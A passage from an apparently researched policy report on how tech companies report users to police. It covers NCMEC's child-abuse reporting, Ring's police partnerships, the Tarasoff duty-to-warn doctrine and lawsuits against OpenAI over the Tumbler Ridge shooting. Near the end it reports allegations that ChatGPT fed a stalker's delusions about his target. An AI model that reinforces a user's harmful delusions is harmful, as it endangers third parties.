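Amazon's 1.1 million reports came from scanning its AI training data, some of it gathered from the public web. A match in that data may show that an illegal image exists somewhere, but there is no customer to investigate. NCMEC found no usable information about an offender or a victim in any of these reports.

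Amazon also left out details that might have made its reports useful. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC complained that the reports did not include the file, its hash, or any information about where Amazon found the match. Without a web address, NCMEC could not even ask a website to take the image down. Amazon had deliberately set its software to match loosely, and a spokesperson acknowledged that this produced "a high percentage of false positives." NCMEC learned of the false positives only in January 2026, after a year of these reports.

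Amazon ticked the "Generative AI" box on the 380,000 reports it sent NCMEC in the first half of 2025. When the New York Times published the figures for that period, it described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Six months later, Bloomberg established that none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image. Companies had been ticking the same box for fake images, text requests and real images in training data. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending the reports and NCMEC for a form that did not let companies distinguish these cases.

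Amazon told Bloomberg that it was being "deliberately cautious," according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*. Removing every possible match from training data is sensible, since Amazon loses only one picture to each false match. But Amazon also used the same loose setting to decide what to report, which left NCMEC to deal with the false matches.

### Why police struggle to choose among reports

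Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former employees of online platforms, eight NCMEC staff and eight US police officers. About a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk, and nearly all the officers specialized in crimes against children. The study is therefore good evidence of how reports go wrong, but not of how often they do.

Its main finding is that two reports can look almost identical to an officer, even though one leads nowhere and the other leads to a child who is still being abused. A report about a single uploaded image once led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his son for abuse. A task force detective may receive 2,000 reports a year, too many to investigate fully. Officers look for names they know, such as those of registered sex offenders, and otherwise rely on experience.

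An estimated 5% to 7.6% of the reports sent to task forces end in an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or help for a child facing sexual blackmail. These estimates come from people inside the system, but if they are roughly right, these reports are much more productive than most bank reports.

Many reports are poor because the provider leaves out something it knows. Some give the IP address from an old login instead of the one the user had when uploading the image. Others contain a meme that people share as a joke or in outrage, but the company hasn't ticked the box for memes, so an officer may get a warrant just to view it. One officer received reports that listed a series of password changes. He guessed that someone had hacked the account but felt he still had to investigate its owner. He would have given the case a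 lower priority if the company had written that it suspected a hack.

Some companies avoid writing down such suspicions in case they turn out to be wrong and damage a prosecution. Grossman and colleagues prefer the practice of a company that explains what it suspects and tells the police to verify it. This practice seems right for reports of violent threats too. A reviewer who thinks a user is probably writing fiction but cannot be sure should tell the police so.

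Officers also complained that companies mark too many reports as urgent. They put other work aside to respond, then find that the suspect is in West Africa. Some believe that companies overuse the urgent label to shift the blame if a child comes to harm, which would be another kind of defensive reporting.

Fear of blame affects police departments too. Two police departments and a state paid $10.5 million to settle a lawsuit over the six months that passed between a report and the arrest of an abusive foster parent. Some local departments have since stopped working with their task force, partly to avoid liability for reports they fail to investigate in time.

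### What has improved since 2024

Some of the Stanford recommendations were soon adopted. Besides the longer storage period, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) lists a free guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how to report well. Google now translates reports for some foreign police forces, and in Thailand 43 translated reports helped identify 47 victims.

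NCMEC also publishes the names of companies whose reports are often incomplete. For 2025, the list included Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters. More than half of each company's reports didn't include enough information to show where the offense happened. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026. Publicity may have helped, though NCMEC does not explain why they improved.

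Across the industry, more than 10% of reports still had this problem in 2025. Companies also label AI-generated images poorly. From 2023 to 2025, they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff found more than 158,000, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Whether an image is AI-generated matters to police who are trying to find a real child quickly. Google has since started tagging such files automatically, and tagged about 50,000 in 30 days.

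### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021, a nurse asked a California father for photos of an infection on his toddler's genitals because many doctors' offices were closed during the pandemic. His wife sent the photos through the medical provider's message system, the doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the child recovered.

The father's phone had also uploaded the photos to Google. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content." Gizmodo reports that Google rejected his appeal. Google also reported him to the CyberTipline without his knowledge, and the San Francisco police served the company with search warrants. About ten months later, he learned that the police had investigated him. They had concluded that "no crime occurred," according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*.

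PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid* reports that Google still refused to reinstate the father's account after the police had cleared him. When the case became public in August 2022, he was still without more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including those of his son's first years. He had also lost his Google phone plan.

Matching against known images could not have caught these photos because they were new, so Google had to judge what they showed without knowing about the nurse's request. The police could find out why he had taken them. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Nobody outside the company knows how many of those users were also innocent.

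### Illegal images and violent sentences

Violent language has no equivalent of a known illegal image. A fingerprint of the sentence "I'm going to kill my boss" would match messages from a huge number of harmless users, and Marek might never type those exact words.

The difference is smaller for new images, as the father's case shows. Even when an image is plainly illegal, the police still have to predict whether the person who uploaded it is abusing a child, which is what they most need to know. Reports of violent users raise the same problem, and it is much less clear whether those users have done anything wrong.

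Online enticement is a closer comparison to violent threats, because an officer has to interpret a conversation. NCMEC received 1.4 million such reports in 2025, up 158% from the year before, and attributes part of the rise to the REPORT Act. More than 800 of them involved an offender who traveled to meet a child. NCMEC's annual figures don't include the number that concerned innocent conversations, which would be worth knowing before creating a similar duty to report violent threats.

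### What a clearing house for threats could copy

A clearing house for violent threats would give companies one place to call. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories, while OpenAI had to ask British Columbia's officials for help reaching the Canadian police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The clearing house's staff could also notice when two companies report the same person, and could include threat assessment specialists, whom a small police force is unlikely to have.

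The office should not copy the rule that NCMEC must make every report available to the police. OpenAI makes so few referrals that a small team could read each one and send back the weak ones. The team would have to work quickly, and a provider should still call the local police directly if someone may die within the hour. A fast track seems feasible, since NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, or about 145 a day. As with NCMEC, a court might treat the office as part of the government, and its staff could then safely read only what the provider's reviewer had already read.

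Standard fields would help even without a new office. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that reports to NCMEC cover who, what, where and when, include enough of a conversation to make its meaning clear, and combine related material about one user. A form for violent threats could use the same structure. It should require the threatening messages and the chatbot's replies, with times, and ask separately about a named target, a weapon and any preparation. It should record which messages a person had read. With such a form, Anthropic could not have given the San Francisco police a summary in place of the messages, and the Brazilian investigators would have received ChatGPT's side of the conversation. Each field needs a single clear meaning, or threats from users could be counted together with passages from novels in training data.

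Feedback to providers is the hardest part of child-abuse reporting to copy because it barely works there. NCMEC gives police a simple way to record what happened to a report, but they seldom use it. NCMEC also avoids giving companies written advice on what to include, because defense lawyers could argue that the companies were searching on the government's instructions. A clearing house for threats could reduce that risk by commenting only on reports it had received and leaving each provider to decide what to search for. With only a few hundred cases a quarter, its staff could phone the officer on each case to ask what the police had found. If the police had found no danger, the clearing house would need to tell the provider, which should then have to reconsider the user's ban.

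## What doorbell cameras show about informal police partnerships

Ring, the doorbell camera maker that Amazon bought in 2018, and individual US police departments arranged their cooperation themselves. No statute created it, whereas statutes require banks and online platforms to make certain reports. Ring has since changed the terms several times, sometimes making it easier for police to get video and sometimes harder. AI providers' proactive referral of violent users also rests on company policy, so Ring's history suggests how such an arrangement can change when the company alone sets the rules.

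### How Ring recruited the police

A Ring doorbell films people who approach a house, and Ring stores the recordings if the owner has a subscription. In 2017, the company launched Neighbors, an app where people share clips and warnings about their area. It also signed up police departments as partners. The Intercept (2022) describes promotional giveaways and discounts for officers. Ring also gave police cash and cameras, but later stopped.

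In return, the police got a simple way to ask for video. An officer investigating a burglary could send a request through Ring to camera owners nearby. Officers could not see how many owners received a request or who declined, according to a fact sheet from the Brazos County Sheriff's Office in Texas. But Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, investigated Ring in 2019 and found that it used "targeted language" to persuade owners to agree, SecurityInfoWatch reported. Ring also urged police to take steps that would get them more video.

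Ring had no control over a recording once officers had downloaded it. According to Markey (2025), Amazon disclosed in 2019 that it set no standard of evidence for requests, no limit on how long police could keep the video, and no restriction on whom they could share it with.

Some departments tried to get around the owner's right to refuse. In a June 2022 letter, Markey described police departments that subsidized doorbells for people who promised to hand over any footage the police asked for. Others lent out doorbells and kept ownership of the recordings. Amazon replied that Ring takes no part in police-run camera registries, including those that give officers direct access to cameras, but it did not address the subsidies or loans.

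For a time, Ring also did something close to proactive referral by forwarding to police incidents that people had posted on Neighbors. It stopped after Markey's 2019 inquiry. Unlike Marek, who has told only a chatbot, those people had already told their neighbors.

### More police, and more rules

About 400 police forces had joined Ring's network by August 2019. Fight for the Future's *Amazon admits it has enacted zero civil liberties protections* (2019), a press release from a group that campaigns against Ring, put the number above 600 that November. By July 2022, it was 2,161. Senator Markey's office (2022) called this a more than fivefold increase since November 2019, but that calculation seems to start from the August figure. The increase from 600 was about 3.6-fold, which is still very fast, and no legislature had voted on the network.

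Ring added safeguards as the network grew. It made more than 100 changes during a two-year audit by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, according to Amazon's letter to Markey (2022). Officers had been emailing users directly to ask for video, which raised concerns that they were neglecting the warrant process (Vantine, 2022). One of the changes required departments, from 2021, to post a public "Request for Assistance" on Neighbors if they wanted video through the app. Residents could then see what their police were asking for, which they cannot do with an AI provider's referrals.

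In an emergency, Ring could give police video without the owner's consent. Amazon told Markey that Ring had used this exception 11 times so far in 2022. Officers had to fill in a form, and Ring decided in good faith whether someone was in imminent danger. Amazon did not say how many of these requests Ring turned down, so it is impossible to tell from the 11 cases whether Ring was strict.

Markey also asked Amazon to make several of its reforms permanent, including no longer giving gifts to the police or having staff alert officers to posts. Amazon answered that Ring "stands by the commitments" it had made, but did not call them permanent.

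In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, charged Ring with letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. Over several months, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from women's cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring could not determine how many other employees had done something similar because it had not tracked who watched which videos. Hackers also got into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers. The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million, delete old videos and anything it had built from them, and adopt safeguards on human review.

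The FTC's announcement does not mention the police, but the case is directly relevant to AI providers because referrals depend on staff reading private conversations. A provider that does not record which employee opened which conversation, and why, cannot show that its staff read only what they needed to.

### The police lose the request tool and get it back

In January 2024, Ring closed the tool that police used to request and collect video through its Neighbors app. *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post* (Kuhn, 2024) presented the closure as part of a move beyond crime and safety, alongside a new category for funny and heartwarming videos. Police could still post on the app and ask Ring for video in an emergency.

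The closure lasted about 19 months. In April 2025, Ring's founder announced a partnership with Axon, which makes TASER weapons and police body cameras. *Ring announces plans to work with Axon to bring Community Request service* (Siminoff, 2025) describes how the replacement works. An investigator uses Axon's software to draw a boundary on a map, enter an investigation code and set a time window. Axon sends the request to Ring, which posts it publicly and notifies camera owners inside the boundary. Any clip an owner shares goes to Axon's evidence system.

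When the service launched that September, Ring (2025) stressed that owners could ignore a request without the police finding out. The new requests had tighter limits than the private emails of 2019, but they also involved Axon, another company with its own interests. At launch, only agencies that used Axon's evidence system could send requests, which gave other departments a reason to buy it.

In October 2025, Ring (2025) announced a similar link with Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read license plates. According to a letter from Congressman Krishnamoorthi (2026), Texas authorities had already used Flock's network to look for a woman who had had an abortion, searching 83,000 cameras, including some in states that protect abortion access.

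Then, in February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs in recordings from nearby cameras. Many viewers realized that similar technology could look for people. Ring had also recently added facial recognition to its doorbells, though owners have to turn it on. Days after the advertisement, Ring canceled the Flock link. Ring (2026) cited the time and resources the project would take, and said that no customer's video had ever gone to Flock. Krishnamoorthi attributed the cancellation to public pushback, an explanation that fits the timing better.

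The cancellation did not end requests through Axon, and the police presence on Neighbors has kept growing. Police in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, joined in August 2026, according to *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform* (dougraflik, 2026). The number of enrolled police agencies grew by about a quarter in just over three years, according to figures in a November 2025 letter from Amazon (2025), although Ring had closed the request tool for much of that time.

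| Agencies on Ring's public safety service | July 2022 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 2,161 | 2,723 |
| Fire departments | 455 | 626 |
| Public health | 0 | 0 |
| Animal services | 0 | 43 |
| Homelessness, addiction, mental health and related services | 0 | 27 |
| Others | 0 | 157 |

Ring had said it would try to recruit agencies other than the police, to counter the risk of over-policing. It recruited some, but it still has about 100 police departments for each agency that deals with homelessness, addiction or mental health. AI providers could easily end up with the same imbalance. A provider that intends to send some cases to crisis services has to build connections with them as deliberately as it does with the police.

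### A change that Ring cannot fully reverse

Ring's newest limit on police access is a form of encryption that Amazon announced in August 2026. Ring holds a copy of the key to each video, uses it for features such as alerts, and then deletes it. According to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*, Ring keeps the copy for at most 24 hours. Once the copy is deleted, only the owner and people the owner has chosen can unlock the video. The rollout began in September, and the system will eventually become the default worldwide.

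In *Ring = ICE*, Fight for the Future, which had spent years attacking Ring, called the change a victory but noted that the partnership with Axon remains. Despite the encryption, police can still ask owners for recordings, and owners can still share whatever they like. Ring may also still be able to help in the first 24 hours, when a kidnapping victim most needs help. But police can no longer get old recordings from Ring without asking the owner.

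This is a stronger protection than Ring's promises because even if the company abandoned the system next year, it could not recover the keys it had already deleted.

A chatbot provider could copy part of the idea by scanning messages as they arrive, keeping the flagged conversations, and deleting its key to the rest after a day. It could then no longer give police years of what a harmless user had confided. But threats would be harder to interpret, because a reviewer who saw Marek's message about the gun would have nothing from the previous three weeks unless the software had flagged an earlier conversation.

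### What doorbell footage does for the police

Ring's best example of the benefits is a shooting near Brown University in Rhode Island in December 2025. The Providence police sent a request through the app, and within hours seven people had shared 168 videos. One video revealed a new witness, who helped the police identify the suspect's vehicle. Ring told this story in the post that announced the end of the Flock project, so it had a reason to choose a flattering case. But if the account is accurate, voluntary sharing helped solve a serious crime while the gunman was still at large.

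Police in Santa Monica, California, also valued the old tool and said that losing it would have some impact on investigations (Casuso, 2024, *Ring Discontinues App Police Use to Request Video Footage*). Theirs is an informed opinion, but they did not quantify the impact.

Ring also points to the New York University audit's finding, quoted by Amazon, that most requests concerned relatively serious crimes, such as shootings, burglaries and stolen vehicles. This is evidence against the fear that police would mainly use doorbells to pursue petty offenses, but it does not show how many of those crimes the video helped to solve.

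Comparing streets with and without doorbell cameras can overstate or understate the cameras' effect on crime, because people who buy them may live in areas where burglary is already rising, or may be more careful about locking their doors. Ring's reversals allow a better comparison. Researchers could compare departments that had used the request tool heavily before January 2024 with those that had hardly used it, and see whether the share of burglaries they solved diverged after the tool closed. If the tool mattered, the heavy users' share should have fallen relative to the others' after it closed, then recovered once they could send requests through Axon.

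AI providers create similar opportunities whenever they change their referral thresholds. OpenAI loosened its criteria around the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If it released the outcomes of referrals under the old and new criteria, researchers could check whether the additional reports led police to real plots or mostly to harmless users.

Solving a crime is also easier than predicting one. The Providence police knew that someone had been shot, and roughly where and when, so they could ask for a few hours of video from a few streets. A provider that reports Marek is asking the police to act before anything has happened, so we can learn little from the Brown case about how useful the report would be.

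### How the cooperation widened

Ring's cooperation with the police could begin quickly because it required only a company and a willing department. The audit that Markey cites in his 2022 letter warned that Ring makes police surveillance possible without public cost, debate or approval. A department usually has to find money for its own network of street cameras, but residents buy the Ring cameras, so officials may never have to ask whether the town wants them.

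Police departments that promoted Ring helped it sell doorbells, and each new doorbell made the network more useful to the police. Nobody in this arrangement represented the delivery drivers and passersby whom the cameras film.

People bought Ring cameras to see who was at the door. Ring then added a social network, police requests for footage, facial recognition and Search Party, a feature that looks for lost dogs. Krishnamoorthi's letter cites a leaked email, reported by 404 Media, in which Siminoff told staff that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and that it or similar features would later help "zero out crime in neighborhoods." Siminoff was describing an ambition, not an existing product, and Ring describes Search Party as a tool for finding dogs. But the feature was on by default, and owners needed six steps to turn it off. If the company later wanted to search for people, it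 would already have most of the system it needed.

Police requests moved from private emails to public posts, disappeared, and later came back with a required investigation code and time limit. Overall, specific safeguards at Ring improved while its network and technical abilities grew. The safeguards usually improved after outsiders had drawn attention to a problem.

### Where AI providers fit the pattern

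AI providers can also expand their cooperation with the police without a new law. OpenAI changed its own criteria so that they no longer require evidence of a target, means and timing, and it promised in a letter to a minister that Canadian police would have a direct contact. No legislature voted on either change, though both may be sensible.

Several providers' policies have broad clauses on property that make it easy to expand reporting further. A provider with such a clause could start reporting shoplifters or vandals without changing its policy, and its users might not notice.

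Ring could use police partnerships to sell doorbells, but an AI provider is unlikely to win subscribers by advertising that it reports them. Reporting benefits the provider mainly by protecting it from blame, lawsuits and stricter regulation. AI providers also sell their models to governments, which gives them another reason to stay on good terms with officials. A company bidding for a contract with a police or security agency may find it awkward to tell that agency it is asking for too many reports. This is a reason for providers to keep sales staff out of referral decisions, though it does not prove that a contract has influenced any report.

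Ring's Super Bowl advertisement alarmed current and potential customers, whom Ring risked losing if it ignored them. By contrast, most of the pressure on AI providers since the Tumbler Ridge shooting has been to report more. A few arrests over angry messages have attracted criticism, but the people most affected are isolated and often embarrassed by what they wrote. AI providers may therefore expand their reporting more readily than Ring expanded its work with the police, and face less pressure to reverse it.

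### The advantage of being able to change quickly

An advantage of voluntary arrangements over laws is that companies can correct them quickly. Ring canceled the Flock project within days of the advertisement. The FTC, by contrast, settled with Ring in 2023 over weaknesses that hackers had exploited in 2017 and 2018. In banking, FinCEN took until 2025 to correct a misreading of its 2000 suggestion about repeat reports.

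Being able to change the criteria quickly matters for reports of violent users because nobody yet knows the best threshold. If OpenAI finds that most of its weaker referrals lead police to novelists, it can tighten its criteria the same day, whereas a legislature might need years to amend a law that set the looser criteria.

But Ring brought back police requests as easily as it had dropped them. It cannot drop its obligations under the FTC settlement when public attention moves on, because the settlement has the force of a court order. Acting quickly also helps only if the company learns about its mistakes. Journalists can find a bad police request on Ring because the requests are public and searchable, but outsiders cannot look up OpenAI's referrals.

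As a compromise between a fixed law and complete discretion, a provider could adjust its detection software and criteria as it learns, but publish every change and give notice before adding a new kind of crime to the list. The provider could still adapt almost as quickly as it could with complete discretion, and it would be harder to expand the list without anyone noticing.

### The person who can refuse

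The most important difference between the two arrangements is who controls the information. A doorbell owner who gets a police request can watch the clip, decide that it shows only a neighbor's teenager walking home, and ignore the request. Because thousands of owners decide separately, the police need cooperation from many people with no stake in the investigation. This check is imperfect, since Consumer Reports notes that Ring turns on some sharing features by default, and emergency disclosures bypass the owner, but it still gives someone outside the company and the police a chance to refuse.

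Marek has no such chance. He is both the source of the information and the suspect, and the provider sends his messages without asking him. Asking would defeat the purpose if he means to shoot his manager, so a provider cannot simply copy Ring's system of consent.

He is more like the teenager in the video, who cannot refuse either. Amazon told Markey that people who want someone else's recording of them deleted should contact the camera's owner. Someone who doesn't know which doorbell filmed them will find that hard to do, but the owner is at least a neighbor who may know them and can be reasoned with. When a chatbot provider considers reporting Marek, only its own staff decide whether the police receive his words.

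## Liability for reporting and for staying silent

The family of Marek's manager may sue the provider for not reporting him if he shoots her, and Marek may sue it for calling the police if he was joking and officers burst into his home. The provider has reason to consider both lawsuits, but it will probably worry far more about the family's.

US law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. For example, a man who overhears Marek's threat in a bar would generally have no legal duty to warn anyone. Courts make an exception for people who have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner. They also hold people responsible for dangers they helped create, even without such a relationship. The lawsuits against OpenAI rely on both ideas.

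### What *Tarasoff* decided

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff, who was away for the summer. The psychologist told the campus police, by phone and in writing, that Poddar should be confined. Officers questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Poddar stopped going to therapy, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents before he killed her that October.

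*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) was brought by the parents of a woman killed by a therapist's patient. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. They might do this, for example, by warning the victim or calling the police. The court based this duty on the relationship between therapist and patient.

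The same court held that the campus police were not liable. They had known about the threat and had met Poddar, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff. Knowing about a threat was therefore not enough to create a duty, which is a helpful precedent for an AI company sued for not reporting a user.

Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill some young child in his neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the boy had not identified a victim. In 1985, the state legislature passed section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which makes a therapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist is no longer liable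 for failing to foresee violence that the patient did not threaten. A therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four with no such rule.

### Whether the duty saved lives

Therapists objected that patients would stop confiding in them. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across US states as they adopted these duties at different times, and found that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided therapy or hidden their violent thoughts, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients.

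There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons unrelated to therapy, such as the crack trade, which reached different states at different times. Courts created some of the duties through a series of rulings, so it is hard to date them exactly. An effect equal to 5% of all homicides is also large, given that Jeffrey Swanson, who studies violence and mental illness, has estimated that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4% of violence in the United States. The duty would have had to more than double the killings by people with serious mental illness, unless most of the extra killers had milder problems.

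Therapists also misunderstood the duty. *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (Givelber, Bowers and Blitch, 1984) surveyed therapists in several large US cities and found that many thought the ruling always required them to warn the victim. It required only reasonable care. Many therapists outside California also thought the ruling bound them. AI companies might overreact to a new duty in the same way.

This research doesn't support the assumption that a duty to warn saves lives, though it doesn't prove that *Tarasoff* led to more deaths. A duty on AI companies could backfire in a similar way if it drove troubled users to tools that nobody scans. But someone who gives up on a chatbot may lose much less help than someone who gives up on a therapist.

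### The argument for extending the duty to AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts could impose a narrow version of the *Tarasoff* duty on AI companies, and acknowledges several of the difficulties. The argument needs four premises:

1. The company knew about the threat.
2. It could foresee that the user would hurt someone.
3. It could have done something useful about it.
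4. Its relationship with the user is enough like a therapist's to make it responsible.

**Knowledge.** Writing in Fortune in May, Lior (2026) proposed that the duty should arise only when software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. Both happened with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first OpenAI account. *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit over a man's suicide, is less clear. According to the father's complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and the company never restricted it. Under Lior's rule, even 38 flags would create no duty if no employee had reviewed them.

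The main objection is that such a rule punishes companies for scanning conversations, because a company that never scans them never knows about a threat and so never has a duty. Lior expects courts to reject this kind of willful blindness. They probably would if a company switched off a working system to avoid lawsuits. They would find it harder to condemn a company that had built a chatbot whose conversations it cannot read, as Meta has in WhatsApp, because protecting users' privacy is a legitimate reason to build one.

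**Foreseeability.** Lior concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence. A jury will see the user who killed someone but not the thousands who wrote similar things and hurt nobody, so the killing will look more predictable than it was. Nothing made public so far shows that the Tumbler Ridge shooter named a victim in the conversations OpenAI reviewed, and a California court that followed *Thompson* could dismiss the claim for that reason alone.

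The families allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the threat was credible. If that is true, a jury would not have to decide whether the company should have foreseen the danger, because its staff had foreseen it. But if liability depends on what reviewers conclude, a company has an incentive to tell them not to write their conclusions down.

**Ability to act.** A provider can easily restrict an account or call the police, but doing so might not have prevented the killing. In *Tarasoff*, a psychologist warned the police about a man he had treated, and they released him anyway. Families who persuade a court that a duty existed could therefore still lose because they cannot prove that a report would have prevented the killing.

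Unlike a therapist, a provider controls the other side of the conversation and can change how the chatbot responds to a user who talks about killing people. That control strengthens the case for a duty to protect, but it has little to do with a duty to call the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, argued in an October court filing that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

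That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the duty comes from the court's ruling in *Tarasoff*, and courts can extend their own rulings. Section 43.92 only protects licensed therapists from some lawsuits. If courts extended the duty to a company that is not a therapist, the company might not get that protection. It could then be liable for failing to act on threats it should have recognized, while a therapist can be liable only if the patient actually made a threat.

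OpenAI's position is also in tension with another of its arguments. *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, reports that Altman has pointed out that the law protects what people tell their therapists and suggested that conversations with AI might deserve similar protection. Ryan Calo, the lab's co-director, responded that this confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending.

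The better objection is that a therapist agrees to treat one patient, while OpenAI offers a general tool to more than a billion people. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a website owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from a dealer he had met there. ChatGPT takes part in the conversation, as that website did not, but it still seems a stretch to say that OpenAI has taken every user into its care. A duty is much easier to justify for an app sold as therapy. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls a proposal to apply *Tarasoff* to such apps legally plausible.

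Lior also argues that AI companies should find it easier than therapists to warn a victim, because they have made a much weaker promise of confidentiality. This is correct, but confidentiality was the reason against the duty to warn in *Tarasoff*. A special relationship justified the duty, and a weaker promise of confidentiality does not establish one between an AI company and its users.

The relationship is the hardest of the four premises to establish for a general-purpose chatbot, and knowledge is the easiest, at least when an employee has read the conversation.

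### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

According to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, the mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely wounded, filed an early claim against OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. She alleged that the company had "specific knowledge" of a planned mass killing. In April 2026, the families of seven victims, including Gebala, sued OpenAI and Altman in California, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack.

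On September 2, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. These newly allege that OpenAI's public-relations side, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators who wanted to tell the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said the investigators report to Kwon. The complaints make the central claim "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for things they expect to prove but do not yet know firsthand.

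The number of employees who wanted to call the police is also unsettled. McIntyre reports that the plaintiffs claim two reviewers recommended it, not the dozen or so alleged earlier. Internal documents should resolve this if the cases reach discovery.

British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued as well. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province also accuses the company's leaders of rejecting a recommendation to notify the police. With the local school district's suit, there are now 41 cases.

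OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company as saying that the shooting raises questions about Canadian policing, mental-health treatment and gun laws. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs. The choice of court could therefore also affect how much OpenAI has to pay.

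On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment argument may help against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, but it is much less relevant to the claim that employees should have called the police. A federal judge rejected a similar argument in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

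No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report the shooter, but a December 3 ruling could affect the lawsuits. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, in ordering the release of the chat logs, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The dispute was about sealing documents, and OpenAI had the burden of proof, so the finding doesn't settle the question for other cases. If other judges agree, AI companies won't be able to use the Act as an excuse for staying silent, and users they report by mistake won't be able to sue under it.

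Corley also called ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases." Those responses may give the plaintiffs their best argument. If the chatbot made the attack more likely, they can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger, and they would not need to show that it was anything like a therapist.

### Other lawsuits over dangerous users

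In the case closest to *Tarasoff*, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions about her. She also alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated his account and that employees restored it. She then told the company herself that she was his target. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the company acknowledged that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further. He was later arrested and charged with four felonies, including assault with a deadly weapon.

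If Doe's account is accurate, OpenAI knew who was in danger and who was threatening her, which it apparently did not know in the Tumbler Ridge case. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that a therapist can have a duty to protect even when he learns of the threat from the patient's family. Doe could argue by analogy that her report gave OpenAI a similar duty. But she already knew about the danger, so a warning would have given her no new information. One of her claims is negligent entrustment (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the theory used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. It fits her case better than *Tarasoff* does because she wanted OpenAI to keep the user off ChatGPT.

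Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit in favor of similar cases in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was ruling on which court should hear the case, not on whether OpenAI is liable.

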